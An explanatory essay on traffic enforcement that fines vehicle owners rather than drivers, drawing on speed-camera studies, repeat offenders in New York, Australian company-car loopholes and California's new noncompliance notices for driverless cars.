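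Studies that count crashes usually find larger effects near cameras. In the 2014 meta-analysis *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, Høye combined 63 estimates from 15 studies and found that cameras reduced crashes by about 20%. The benefit shrank with distance from the camera. Cameras that measure average speed over a stretch of road, like those in Říčany, reduced crashes by 30%, although that figure rests on only four studies.

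Authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Some of those places were just unlucky and would have had fewer crashes later even without cameras. Høye warns that this could explain part of the 51% fall in fatal crashes in the meta-analysis. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, tried to correct for how authorities choose sites in England. Their method combines a model of which sites get cameras with a model of how many collisions to expect, and it gives the right answer if either model is correct. They estimated that cameras reduced collisions by 15%.

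An older review, *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010), found that every study reported improvements, but that the studies were too varied and too weak in their methods to show how large the effect was. Later work makes a reduction of 15% to 20% near cameras seem plausible, with a lot of variation between places.

### Evidence from places that bill owners

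Maryland sends speed-camera tickets to the registered owner, and Montgomery County, near Washington, has used cameras there since 2007. Hu and McCartt (2016), in *Effects of automated speed enforcement in Montgomery County, Maryland, on vehicle speeds*, compared the county's roads with similar ones in two nearby Virginia counties. About seven and a half years after the programme began, average speeds at camera sites were 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, and cars were 62% less likely to be going more than 10 mph over the limit.

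Crashes also became less severe. The chance that a crash caused a fatal or incapacitating injury fell by 19% because of the cameras themselves, and by a further 30% after the county started moving cameras along a road instead of leaving them in one place. The overall reduction was 39%, which includes a small, statistically insignificant increase after a change in state law. The number of serious crashes may have changed by a different amount, because the total number of crashes could have changed too.

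Moving the cameras probably helped because drivers no longer knew where to brake, much as Czech drivers didn't know the ticketing threshold. The threat of a ticket also seems to have affected driving on roads where the county couldn't use cameras. The insurer-funded institute that carried out the study reports that the likelihood of injuries fell by 27% on 40 mph roads (IIHS, 2015).

This looks like general deterrence, but specific deterrence could explain some of it. In a survey, 95% of the county's drivers knew about the cameras, and 59% had received a ticket. If drivers who get a ticket slow down everywhere, as they seem to have done across the camera zones in Říčany, they would also slow down on 40 mph roads. The county's results can't separate the two effects.

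New York City also bills owners. Gao, Yang and colleagues studied the expansion of its camera programme between 2019 and 2021. Crashes fell by 14%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025). The change wasn't immediate, as the title of NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* indicates. That fits the Czech finding reasonably well. Individual drivers may respond as soon as they get a ticket, but it takes months for enough of them to get one. The New York results may not carry over to other streets because the city uses its cameras only in school zones, which Rutgers School of Criminal Justice lists as a limitation of another 2025 study of the programme.

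The newest evidence is also from Maryland, and it's less rigorous. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026), published in July, covers a period when owners paid $40 if a camera recorded their car at 12 mph or more over the limit. The evaluators found nine cameras with known starting dates and at least 13 months of data. They compared the first full month with the same month a year later. Violations fell at eight of the cameras and rose by 27% at the ninth. The total went from 4,326 to 2,536, a drop of 41%. (The evaluation says 42%, which matches the average of the nine separate changes.)

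Using the same calendar month controls for seasonal differences, but the evaluators had no comparison roads. Some drivers may have switched to other streets, or learned to brake at the camera and speed up afterwards. The decline is about what one would expect from the Montgomery County study and adds only a little to that study's evidence.

The evaluators also looked at about 3.35 million violations by 1.5 million vehicles over two years. About 62% of the vehicles had only one violation. Their drivers may have learned from the first ticket, as in Říčany, or they may have driven through Maryland only once, as a tourist might. The state's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include trips on which people obeyed the limit.

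At the time of the evaluation, more than 1.3 million citations, worth about $54.7 million, were unpaid. Owners of cars registered in Maryland had paid 64% of their citations, compared with 26% for owners of Virginia cars. On average, a $40 citation brought in about $26 from a Maryland car and $10 from a Virginia one. The penalty for Maryland residents is effectively higher than $26, because the state can refuse to renew the registration of a local car with unpaid tickets. Maryland had no such power over Virginia cars, although a law that took effect in October 2026 lets it make agreements with other states to enforce each other's tickets.

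Unpaid tickets may still have some effect. In the Czech event study, the share of rides over the limit fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first three weeks for cars whose owners didn't pay, compared with 8 to 11 points for cars whose owners paid. Paying may not be what caused the difference, since people who ignore fines may also be more inclined to ignore speed limits.

### Who was driving?

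All of this is good evidence that camera tickets sent to owners change driving. It's much weaker evidence that fining one party changes the behaviour of another, because most private cars are probably driven by their owner or by someone in the owner's household. When the owner was driving, owner liability and driver liability fine the same person. When someone else in the household was driving, the owner can talk to them about the ticket at home.

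The Czech data track cars, not drivers, so they can't show whether a ticket affects everyone who drives the car or only the owner. The study estimates that speeding falls by 9.5 percentage points after a ticket. Suppose owners drive 90% of the rides. The average would be the same if speeding fell by 9.5 points among all drivers, or if it fell by about 10.6 points among owners and didn't change among the others. Dušek and Traxler think their estimates may understate how much an individual driver responds, because some later rides are by a different driver who may not know about the ticket. That's reasonable, but it only concerns how well tickets work on the people they reach.

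The wider research doesn't help much either. Amancio and colleagues reviewed 94 studies of cameras and speed, from countries with different rules about who pays. Their summary of the studies' main characteristics lists the type of camera, the speed limit and the kind of street, but not whether the owner or the driver was liable. A better test would use cars whose owner is clearly not the driver. The Czech data include one such group, company cars, whose drivers were slower to respond in the first few weeks after a ticket.

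## Does it matter that the owner, not the driver, is punished?

Hardly anyone has compared places that fine owners with places that fine drivers, which is the obvious way to find out whether it matters who is punished. In September 2023 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began a study costing about $470,000. According to the Transportation Research Board, it will use speed-camera violation records from places with each rule to see how often people speed again. The study is due to finish on 31 December 2026, and the agency hasn't published any results.

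The Board cites one earlier comparison, by Calvert, Overberg and Rust (2019), which covered only a few cities. The cities that held owners liable had more repeat offenders than those that held drivers liable, as critics of owner liability would expect. But owners faced minimum fines of $35 to $75 and no licence points, while drivers faced minimum fines of $160 to $280 and points. The harsher penalties, rather than the choice to punish drivers, may explain the difference.

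The difference in fines could explain part of the gap, though the points could matter more. The minimum fines in the two groups of cities differed by $85 to $245. Goncalves and Mello estimate that an extra $100 cuts reoffending by about 7%, which would make the drivers reoffend about 6% to 17% less often even if nothing else differed.

Repeat offending is also easier to detect under owner liability, because a violation still counts when nobody can identify the driver. Suppose everyone in two cities speeds past a camera twice a year. The owner-liability city records everyone as a repeat offender. If the other city identifies the driver half the time, a quarter of its drivers get two tickets, half get one and a quarter get none, so only a third of the ticketed drivers look like repeat offenders. Shared cars widen the gap. If a husband and wife each get one ticket in the same car, the owner-liability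 city counts one repeat offender and the other city counts two people with one offence each.

California's switch to owner liability won't settle the question either, because the state cut the fine and removed the licence point at the same time. A clean test would need a place that shifted liability from the driver to the owner without changing the penalty.

### New York's repeat offenders

New York City has the largest network of speed cameras in the United States, and some owners there collect hundreds of tickets. Moran (2024), in *Super Speeders*, examined ten years of the city's records. A camera ticket for going more than 10 mph over the limit is $50, regardless of the car's exact speed or previous tickets, and never counts towards suspending a licence. A speeding ticket from a police officer can cost $600 plus an $88 surcharge and carries at least three points, and four such tickets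 within 18 months lead to suspension.

Moran counted the cars that got at least 100 camera tickets for speeding in a single fiscal year. There were none until 2020.

| Fiscal year | Cameras | Speeding tickets | Cars with 100 or more | Most for one car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 938 | 1.1 million | 0 | 39 |
| 2020 | 1,348 | 3.8 million | 4 | 132 |
| 2021 | 1,582 | 4.2 million | 13 | 147 |
| 2022 | 2,279 | 4.7 million | 23 | 195 |
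| 2023 | 2,476 | 6.9 million | 186 | 373 |

These cars had an average of $11,083 in unpaid fines. They also had an average of 35 other violations, including seven for running red lights. Cameras caught them speeding at an average of 58 locations across the city.

Much of the jump in 2023 probably reflects longer camera hours rather than a sudden change in behaviour. On 1 August 2022 the city began running the cameras around the clock, or 168 hours a week. Before that they ran only from 6 am to 10 pm on weekdays, or 80 hours a week. A car that drew 60 tickets a year under the old hours would draw 126 under the new ones with no change in driving, if it sped just as often at night and at weekends.

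Moran also reports that violations per camera-hour fell by 33% after the change, from 1,077 to 729, while the rate for the worst offenders rose by 234%. The units can't be right, because 1,077 violations per camera-hour across around 2,000 cameras would come to about nine billion tickets a year. The figure fits the whole network's tickets per hour of operation, since 4.7 million tickets over 4,160 hours is about 1,130 an hour.

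That still leaves a drop of about a third, but the new hours include the middle of the night, when fewer cars are on the road. Moran found that about 23% of violations happened between 10 pm and 6 am. Without those violations, the hourly rate for the hours from 6 am to 10 pm fell by roughly 22%. This is a rough estimate, because the later figure includes weekends and the earlier one doesn't, but most of the drop probably didn't come from adding the quiet night hours.

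The 234% rise is much less informative. Moran gives the worst offenders' rate as 0.82 violations per camera-hour before the change and 2.75 per day after it, so the units don't match. Both numbers are close to what the whole group of 100-ticket cars would have collected per hour of operation. If that is what they measure, the rise mostly reflects the group's growth from 23 cars to 186. The average car in the group went from 128 tickets a year to 136, an increase of only 6%.

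A deeper problem with comparing these cars with everyone else is that they were selected for having 100 tickets. An owner who got 50 tickets, grew tired of paying and slowed down would never appear in the group. A group defined this way will always seem not to respond to fines, even if fines work on nearly everyone. The 186 cars in 2023 accounted for well under 1% of the tickets, so they show that some people don't respond but are weak evidence of how the typical driver does.

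More recent counts mostly use a lower threshold of 16 tickets a year. *Even More New Yorkers Are Driving Like Absolute Sociopaths* (Robbins, 2026) reports more than 16,500 such drivers by August 2026, 12% more than in the whole of 2025. *Cycle of Rage* (Kuntzman, 2026) reports about 18,000 for the year to the end of September. Both call them drivers, but cameras record plates, so these are counts of cars. The record for a single car rose to 563 tickets in 2024, according to The Drive's *One Audi A6 Has Racked Up $57K in NYC Speeding Fines*. The same Audi topped the list again in 2025 with 259, so the highest count has fallen while the number of repeat offenders has grown.

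### Does owner liability explain the repeat offending?

The Audi's owner had paid $63,744 in fines and owed only $75, according to BK Reader's *Half of NYC's Top Speeders Drive in Brooklyn*. The New York Sun's *New York City’s Most Prolific Speeder Racks Up 563 Tickets* describes another car, with 160 tickets in 2024, whose driver had paid less than $500 of nearly $19,000. Both cars kept speeding, but for different reasons. The Audi's owner seems to have treated the fines as the price of speeding, while the other car's penalty was close to zero in practice.

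Raising the fine might deter owners who find $50 easy to pay, but it would do little about those who don't pay unless the city also got better at collecting. There are probably quite a few owners in the first group. Luxury cars make up 40% of the cars with 16 or more tickets but only 23% of cars in the city, according to MotorBiscuit, and $50 means less to people who can afford a luxury car.

It isn't clear in either case that fining the owner instead of the driver was the mistake. About 90% of the cars that ever reached 100 tickets had ordinary passenger plates, so most of the tickets were probably going to the right household. But these owners escaped an escalating penalty. Maryland's construction-zone cameras had a similar problem, with some owners accumulating dozens of flat $40 citations, according to Fox News' *High rate of repeat offenders raise questions about Maryland traffic camera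 program*.

A legislature can raise an owner's fine with each violation even if no one identifies the driver. Moran suggests $50, $100 and $200 for the first three. If the fine kept doubling, the tenth ticket would cost $25,600. Because tickets accumulate by car, escalating fines would punish a family that shares one car more heavily than a family with two. But they would also give an owner a strong reason to find out who was speeding.

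It is harder to suspend the licence of an owner who might not have been driving, so suspension mostly depends on the police stopping the car, which they don't do very often in New York. According to the city transport department's *New York City Driver Behavior Study*, police wrote just under a million traffic tickets of all kinds in 2019, about 510,000 in 2020 and around 660,000 in 2023. Cameras issued about ten times as many for speeding alone. Richard Robbins's *Super Speeders and Red Light Violators* (2026) found that the drivers whom cameras catch most often get comparatively few police tickets. The drivers who most need the harsher penalty are therefore unlikely to face it.

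### Sending the owner to a class

New York City tried to do more than fine owners. Under a pilot called the Dangerous Vehicle Abatement Program, if a car got 15 speed-camera or five red-light-camera tickets in a year, the city could require its owner to take a safe-driving class within 45 days. If the owner refused, the city could seek to seize the car.

The class could help only if the driver attended. The city wrote to the owner, who could sign an affidavit sending someone else, according to NYC DOT (2023). This was a sensible way to reach the actual driver, but it relied on the owner to identify that person, and an owner who wanted to protect the driver could presumably have sent another relative.

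Most of the program's trouble was in enforcing the penalty. Of the 1,605 owners the city pursued, 885 took the class and 720 didn't, but the city seized only 12 cars. Some owners gave up their plates or transferred the car to someone else, and the city couldn't find others. If the city did seize a car, the owner could usually get it back quickly by taking the class.

Graduates of the program got far fewer camera tickets afterwards, but so did everyone else over the same period, amNY reported, and people who had just had an exceptionally bad year would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The transport department called the effects uncertain and recommended replacing the program. In *Re-Up Program to Curb Reckless Driving*, the city comptroller blamed the department, saying that the program was meant to cover 5,000 vehicles and that the department let nearly half of the owners it did pursue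 ignore it. If the comptroller is right, the pilot provides little evidence of whether a credible threat to take the car would have worked.

### Changing the car instead

The newest proposal is to fit repeat offenders' cars with a device that stops them from speeding. In May 2026 New York's state legislature passed a law allowing the city to require this, and a bill to set up the program came before the City Council in October. *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward* (Sussman, 2026) reports that an owner whose car gets 16 school-zone speed-camera tickets in any 12 months would have to install the device on every car they own, usually at their own expense, though the city would pay for owners on low incomes.

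An owner who didn't install it and then got another camera ticket would owe between $1,500 and $2,500, 30 to 50 times the normal fine. The state could also revoke the car's registration. The bill sets a start date of 26 May 2027, but 26 council members had still not signed on as sponsors in late November, according to Kuntzman.

A speed limiter slows the car down whether the driver is the owner, a teenage son or a neighbour, without anyone having to learn from a ticket. A $50 ticket works only if the owner cares about the money and either drives the car or can influence the person who does. Fitting a limiter is about as close as you can get to changing the software policy of a human-driven car. But it deals only with speeding, so the same driver can still run red lights.

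The plan has several gaps. The device will have an override button, and the city hasn't settled how long an override can last or how much extra speed it will allow. About 32% of the drivers with more than 16 tickets have out-of-state plates, whose registrations New York can't revoke. The order also applies to all of the owner's cars but not to other cars the driver uses, so someone who collected 16 tickets in a parent's car could buy their own and start again with no tickets.

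Speed-limiter laws in the District of Columbia and Virginia didn't count camera tickets, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Michigan legislators are drafting a bill that would count them and would impose a limiter on top of fines or a licence suspension, according to the Daily Press article *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026).

New York City, as an owner, has also put speed limiters in cars that its employees drive. *Mamdani Administration To Add More Speed Control Devices Inside City-Owned Cars* (Kuntzman, 2026) reports that the devices reduced speeding by 64% in 2024, when about 500 city cars had them. The number of cars with limiters reached 1,000 in June 2026, and the city plans to have 3,000 by June 2029, out of a fleet of about 30,000. For comparison, a ticket reduced speeding by about a third in Říčany, though the two studies may not have measured speeding the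 same way.

Because the city owned the cars, it could change them without negotiating with its drivers over who would pay for a ticket. Any fleet owner willing to pay for the equipment can do the same, which makes fining the owner a more useful threat than it would be if the owner could only complain to the driver. But the Council's bill exempts taxis, government vehicles and commercial vehicles that several drivers share, which make up most of the cases where the owner clearly isn't the driver.

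### Company cars

Company cars are the natural test of Sykes's equivalence result, which holds that it doesn't matter whether the law fines the employer or the driver if the two can easily agree on who ultimately pays. They're also the closest human counterpart to cars driven by software, since the company owns the car and someone else makes the driving decisions.

The Czech study by Dušek and Traxler offers some encouraging evidence, as it found little difference between groups of cars in the response to tickets. The response was slower for company cars in the first few weeks, but the researchers describe the difference as minor. The simplest explanation for the delay is that the letter went to an office and took a while to reach the driver.

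If that's right, whether the driver hears about the ticket may matter more than who pays it, since a driver can learn from a forwarded email that the cameras work, even if the company pays the fine. But the study doesn't show how many companies made their drivers repay the fine. Some company cars must also belong to one-person businesses, where the owner and the driver are the same person.

The Australian numbers are much larger and less encouraging. When a camera catches a company car in Victoria, the company is supposed to name the driver, who then gets an ordinary fine and demerit points. If it doesn't, the company pays a much larger fine. Between July 2016 and June 2018, businesses paid more than 50,000 fines of A$3,000 each without naming anyone, according to Bicycle Network's *Demerit-dodging loophole needs to be dropped*, which cites the Herald Sun newspaper. Those fines total about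 A$150 million. For more than 4,000 of the offences, the driver would normally have lost their licence automatically.

Naming the driver was free for the company and would have replaced its fine with a much smaller one. A company that cared only about money should have named the driver every time.

One reason a company might not name the driver is that it doesn't know who was driving. A business with a few vans and no logbook can't say who it was, and the state sets a deadline for naming someone. Fines Victoria's *Has your company received a traffic infringement for more than $3,000?* (2024) warns that not knowing is generally no excuse, which suggests that companies often give that excuse.

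Some companies were protecting the driver. In a report for 2022–23, quoted by CarExpert, Victoria's road safety camera commissioner, Neville Taylor, wrote that executives with full private use of a company car had avoided fines and demerit points this way. Some had been driving fast enough to lose their licences immediately. In New South Wales, the driver who escapes punishment is normally the owner of the business, according to Fleet Auto News.

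Between them, the company and the driver do better by staying silent if

M < F + D

where M is the company's fine, F is the fine the driver would have paid, and D is what avoiding the points is worth to the two of them together. Suppose F is A$400 and M is A$3,846, which was the company fine at the time of Taylor's report. Silence pays if avoiding the points is worth more than A$3,446. A salesman who would lose his licence for three months, and A$20,000 in pay with it, would happily give the company A$3,846 to keep quiet. His employer might not even ask for the money.

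This is the bargaining that the equivalence result describes, but here it undermines the law. The result applies to money, which an employer and employee can transfer between them. They normally can't transfer demerit points, so the driver receives the points whatever the contract says, which is a large part of why points are useful. Victoria let companies pay instead of naming the driver, which replaced the points with a payment. The employer could then pay on the driver's behalf, and the driver's incentive to slow down depended on how the employer responded.

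Licence loss can't explain everything, because the 4,000 offences that would have led to automatic suspension were about 8% of the total. Some of the other drivers must have been close to losing their licences because of earlier points, but A$3,000 is a lot to pay to spare an ordinary employee a few points. Poor records, missed deadlines and bosses protecting themselves probably account for many of the rest. The published count also doesn't include companies that named their drivers, so 50,000 could be most company offences or a small share of them.

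### Charging companies more for silence

Both Australian states responded by raising the penalties for failing to name the driver. Victoria made it an offence to do so three or more times in 12 months. At the rates in Taylor's report, the three ordinary fines come to A$11,538 and the extra penalty can add A$23,077, so three failures can cost about A$11,500 each. That would stop a company from protecting a driver who faces only a few points. It still might not be enough in the salesman's case, where the licence was worth A$20,000. A company that fails to name the driver only twice in 12 months doesn't face the extra penalty.

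Businesses in New South Wales were paying fines for about 7,000 offences a year without naming the driver. In 2021 the state introduced court fines of up to A$22,000 for each failure to name the driver. The transport minister, Andrew Constance, said, "If you speed then you should be fined – not your employer". The state also let police confiscate a company vehicle's plates, or impound the vehicle, when they stopped an employee going more than 45 km/h over the limit. It is harder for a company to treat that penalty as a business expense, because it loses the use of the vehicle.

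It isn't clear how well any of this worked. A 2019 report identified the loophole in Victoria, and the commissioner was still asking for progress on closing it in his 2022–23 report. An earlier commissioner, Stephen Leane, had proposed giving demerit points to the company itself and suspending the vehicle's registration when the driver would have lost their licence. Either change would replace a fine with a restriction that the company couldn't avoid by paying.

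Even a large fall in the number of unnamed drivers would not settle the main question, which is whether the tougher rules made the roads safer. A company could start keeping better logs and name every driver, and those drivers might go on speeding until they ran out of points. To answer that question, someone would have to compare how company cars were driven before and after the rules changed.

Most of the Australian problem disappears when the driver is software, because there's no licence to protect and nobody to name as the driver. But many companies paid A$3,000 fines that they could have avoided with a logbook and a form, even though a single fine cost much more than the form. Small companies that get one fine every few years may never get round to changing their procedures, and an owner of a few driverless cars could be just as slow to ask for a software fix.

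### When the company is meant to pay

British Columbia took the opposite approach from Australia. Since 1 September 2018, the owner of a car caught by one of the province's intersection cameras has been responsible for the ticket and unable to transfer it to the driver, according to DriveSmartBC's *Do BC Intersection Camera Tickets Add Penalty Points?* The ticket carries no points. In 2025 the province issued 86,416 tickets for running red lights and 41,871 for speeding.

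The province changed how it treated owners who weren't driving, which in principle would be a useful experiment. But it made the change as part of an expansion of the camera program, so a simple comparison of crashes before and after 2018 couldn't separate the effects of the two.

Such fines can become routine, as they have for delivery companies in New York City. The city's Stipulated Fine Program has let companies pay reduced parking fines if they give up the right to contest them. This needn't weaken the incentive to park legally. If a company expects to get four out of ten $100 tickets dismissed, it already expects to pay an average of $60 per ticket, so a guaranteed $60 fine just avoids the hearings. A larger discount, though, makes double-parking cheaper for the companies that do it most. In either case, the fine has little to do with how an individual driver behaves. A driver with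 150 parcels and no legal place to stop will double-park, and only the company can change the route or the number of parcels.

British Columbia can consider withdrawing a company's ticket if the company shows due diligence, meaning that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the violation. The company might produce a written policy against speeding, evidence that it chose its drivers carefully, a record of warnings and dismissals, and a log of who had the vehicle.

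A due diligence defence rewards the company for what it can control and gives it a reason to keep a log, without requiring anyone to give the driver's name to the state. Its weakness is that a company can have an excellent policy and drivers who ignore it. Under strict liability, that company would keep paying until the driving improved, but the defence may let it stop once the paperwork is in order. The defence is also harder to use for parents who lend the family car to a teenager, since few have a written disciplinary procedure.

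## Who is held responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic law?

One Friday night in late September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat. The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The officers issued no citation because there was no driver to cite, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). The department joked online that its citation books had no box for "robot". Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the department also told Waymo about the violation and said it hoped for some reprogramming.

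California police could cite only a human driver for a moving violation, such as speeding or an illegal turn, and the citation went on that person's licence. They therefore could not cite Waymo when they saw one of its driverless cars commit such a violation. Waymo had always been liable for parking tickets, which don't depend on who was driving, and it got 589 of them in 2024. It can also get camera tickets wherever the law bills the registered owner, as California's new red-light law does.

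### How California's notice works

California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law by Assemblymember Phil Ting, took effect on 1 July 2026. It created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which a police officer issues to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology. For Waymo's Jaguars, the notice goes to Waymo, which fits the driving system, rather than to Jaguar.

If the San Bruno stop happened today, the officer could tell Waymo's remote operator that a notice was coming. The officer would then fill in a form giving the violation, date, time, place and number plate, and confirming that the car was driving itself. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to the industry, tells officers to leave the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, though they can also hand it to any company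 staff who come to the scene.

Waymo would have 72 hours to send the notice to the department. If the officer thought the U-turn had put somebody at risk, they could mark the form for priority review, and Waymo would have only 24 hours.

After a traffic stop, the California DMV relies on the company to report its own car, because the department's *Order to Adopt* tells officers to send it a copy of the notice only when they issue one without stopping the car. It is also somewhat unclear when the company's 72-hour reporting deadline starts. Section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code counts from when the officer issues the notice, but the department's rules count from when the manufacturer receives it. A notice left in the glove compartment of an empty car might go unread until the car returns to its depot.

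A company that fails to forward a notice risks having its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. A single notice about a U-turn is unlikely to do a company much harm, so hiding one would be foolish.

The department can then require much more than the form, including sensor data, video, and the software's braking and steering commands. It can also send the company questions, such as which software version the car was running, what the company has done about the problem, and whether other cars have had the same type of incident.

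That last question may be the most useful part of the system. The officer in San Bruno saw one car make one illegal turn, but the company could find in its logs that the whole fleet makes the same turn 50 times a week. A traffic ticket penalises only the violation that somebody saw, whereas a notice about that violation can lead the department to others that no officer saw, provided that it asks and the company searches its logs honestly.

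### Does the notice carry a fine?

The statute defines the notice and sets the deadline for forwarding it, but includes no fine or other payment. The department's rules on notices include no fine either. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute whether the violation happened.

The notices that police issue for a driverless car's moving violations in California are reports to the regulator, but much of the press described them differently. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* called them traffic tickets, and newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) said that officers would be able to fine manufacturers directly. The California DMV's own press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), added to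 the confusion by saying that police can now "cite" companies for moving violations before describing the reporting process.

Ting's bill originally did provide for tickets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an amendment on 23 August 2024, about a week before the end of the legislative session, replaced them with notices. The courts had objected. In a letter dated 2 August, the Judicial Council, which runs California's state courts, called the plan for traffic courts "not operationally viable". The letter, by Jasperson (2024), in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*, gives three main reasons:

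- Traffic penalties are meant for individuals. When people don't pay, the state can suspend their licences or take the money from their wages, and it wasn't clear how this would work on a manufacturer.
- A manufacturer might never receive the citation, particularly if it sold cars with autonomous features and the DMV didn't have its correct details.
- A court case is a slow way to tell a company that its car is malfunctioning. The car could keep breaking the law while unpaid fines piled up.

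The first two reasons are weak when applied to Waymo. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to a Waymo spokesman, the company pays its parking tickets through a city program for fleets. Waymo also needs a state permit to operate, so it has good reasons not to ignore a court. The third reason is better, because it concerns how quickly the engineers hear about the fault. But it supports sending the company a report, and the state could send both a report and a bill.

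Another reason Ting gave for dropping the tickets was that a company worth billions of dollars would treat them as a cost of doing business. Human drivers worry about points on their licences, he said, but Waymo would never get enough points to put it out of business. He told Mission Local, "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies." He wanted the department to have data, and Assemblymember Phil Ting's office (2024) said the department could adjust companies' permits if it had enough.

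This is the problem of treating fines as prices, and Ting was probably right about small fines. But his argument works only against ordinary traffic fines. It doesn't rule out a larger fine for companies, set high enough that a fix would cost less than paying the fines.

The Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, said the amended bill gave robots and their owners an advantage over working people. One of its officials compared the notice to a courtesy note. The union has an interest in slowing driverless vehicles, but its complaint about unequal treatment is accurate as far as money goes. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and a frequent critic of the industry, also thought it "kind of crazy" to treat machines better than people. He still considered the bill an improvement because the state would get data that the companies had kept secret.

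According to the legislature's analysis, the bill didn't establish what would happen to a manufacturer after a notice. The trucking magazine Land Line reported that lawmakers left that, including any penalties, to the DMV. The department then wrote rules that rely entirely on the permit.

California has since returned to fines for one kind of behaviour. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor was seeking fines for driverless cars that get in the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). By October the state had its own rule, which penalises a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Blocking a fire engine does much more harm than most illegal turns and is easier to prove, so it's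 a reasonable place to start. But the rule also suggests that officials didn't always find the threat to the permit sufficient.

### What is the threat to the permit worth?

The department can restrict a company's permit by reducing the number of cars, the area they cover or the hours they run, or by requiring a person in the car. Usually it must give 30 days' written notice, and the company can ask for a hearing. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

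A restriction stays in place until the company shows the department how it has dealt with the fault, whereas a fine ends the matter once the company pays, whether or not the software has changed. A restriction also reduces violations in the meantime by keeping cars off the road.

A notice's deterrent effect depends on how likely it is to lead to a restriction. Suppose a restriction would cost a company $5 million in lost fares, and each notice makes one more likely by one in a thousand. Each notice has an expected cost of $5,000, or 50 times the $100 camera ticket. If the increase is only one in a million, the expected cost is $5 and the company can more or less ignore the notice.

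Officers also see only a small share of violations. The statute requires an officer to observe the violation, so a camera can't be used to issue a notice. If police see one violation in a thousand, even a notice with an expected cost of $5,000 adds only $5 to the expected cost of each violation. But the department can look for similar violations in the company's logs, so the true figure could be much higher.

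The rules don't say how many notices lead to a restriction, so nobody outside the department can fill in these numbers. Jonathan Groveman, a department spokesman, said only that the department may act if a manufacturer can't correct a problem or if violations continue. His comments appeared in a Los Angeles Times story that the Miami Herald ran as *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. A California driver, by contrast, can look up how many points bring a suspension.

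The vagueness could deter violations, because a company that doesn't know where the limit is may leave itself a margin, as drivers in Říčany did when the police kept the ticketing threshold secret. But a company that collects 200 notices without consequence will probably conclude that notices don't matter.

A fixed number of notices would also be a poor trigger. Suppose one company has 4,000 cars and gets 40 notices in a year, while another has 100 cars and gets four. The larger company has ten times as many notices, but its cars get them at a quarter of the rate. The department could adjust for this because companies must report how many miles their cars drive.

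The department appears to have published no count of the notices issued since July, so it's impossible to say whether police use them much. A low count could mean either that the cars drive well or that officers don't think it worth stopping an empty car to fill in a form that carries no fine.

### Sending the notice to whoever can fix the software

California chose to make the manufacturer liable for a driverless car's moving violations, rather than the registered owner, who is liable for parking violations. Groveman explained that the cars run on a mix of hardware and software, so the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

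Whether a letter goes to the owner or the manufacturer hardly matters for Waymo's own fleet, because Waymo develops the driving system, runs the service and is responsible for the cars. Either letter would reach the same company. The choice will matter more if people start buying driverless cars, and the department's rules already provide for privately owned ones.

The penalty and who receives it can depend on whether a police officer or a camera detects the violation. Suppose a family's driverless car runs a red light. If an officer sees it, the notice goes to the manufacturer, which can correct the software but owes no fine. If a camera records it, a city using the new red-light law would presumably send a $100 ticket to the family, which can't correct the software.

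Sending notices to the manufacturer also helps when ownership is spread out. If 1,000 owners each have ten cars with the same fault, the manufacturer and the department would both receive the notices for all 10,000 cars and could see that the owners' problems had the same cause. The manufacturer would still need a reason to pay for the fix, and that reason is again the threat to its permit.

The arrangement depends on knowing that the software was driving. This is easy when the driver's seat is empty. If someone is sitting there, the officer must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, and that person has an incentive to say it was. The car's data should usually settle the question, but the manufacturer holds it and has an incentive to say the technology was not engaged.

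### Texas, the United Kingdom and Germany

Arizona and Texas have closed the same gap by letting police cite robotaxis. Officers there can issue a ticket or a warning, as they can with human drivers. In Arizona, the citation goes to whoever is testing or operating the car, under a 2018 executive order from the governor.

Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the car's operator when police assess whether the car obeyed traffic law, even if that owner is nowhere near the car. Police can then issue the owner an ordinary ticket and fine. The owner of the driving system isn't necessarily the owner of the car. A robotaxi company that uses its own software owns both. When a family buys a car with the software installed, it's less clear who owns the system, since the family might only have a licence to use it.

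The Texas approach was simple to introduce because it needed no new kind of penalty. But, as Ting described, a fine set for individuals means very little to a large company. In 2025 Texas kept the fine and added a requirement that companies get state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially. The state can suspend that authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in separating the user from responsibility for the driving. The government must authorise a car before it may drive itself, and a company, typically the carmaker or the software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must be of good repute and in good financial standing, which reduces the risk that nobody can pay.

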